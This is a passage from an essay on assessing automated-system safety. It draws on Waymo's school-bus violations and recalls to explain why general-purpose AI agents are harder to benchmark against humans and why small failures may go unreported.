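On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators. An assessor would probably have listed that assistant as a safeguard. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers do not set a high standard here. A fair comparison between them and Waymo would need the rate of passing per encounter with a stopped bus, rather than per mile.

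In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March.

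Waymo has recalled its software for other faults too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. Another NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

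### What general-purpose agents lack

Each of these products has a fairly fixed job. A fracture program reads X-rays, and a Waymo car drives on certain roads in certain cities. This makes a fair comparison with people possible, because police records show how often human drivers crash in the same places. An email assistant's work is more varied, since its owner may ask it to find a plumber one day and sort out a relative's estate the next. There is also no comparable record of how many letters human secretaries send to the wrong person, or what share of their letters that is.

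Exposure is harder to define for an AI agent than for a car. Miles are a good unit for most crashes, though a poor one for incidents involving school buses. An email assistant would need several units, such as messages sent, web pages opened and files deleted, because some sessions, such as those spent sorting newsletters, give it little chance to do harm. Judging by Waymo and its competitors, some vendors might publish such counts voluntarily, but many would not.

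The third difference is reporting. Car companies must report crashes, and medical device manufacturers must report problems with their devices. For agents, legal duties to report are newer and mostly limited to serious incidents, so a run of small failures like the early school bus cases could go unrecorded. Austin's school district could also count Waymo's school bus violations without the company's help, because its buses carry cameras that photograph any car passing the stop arm. By contrast, people may never find out that an assistant has sent their bank letter to a stranger.
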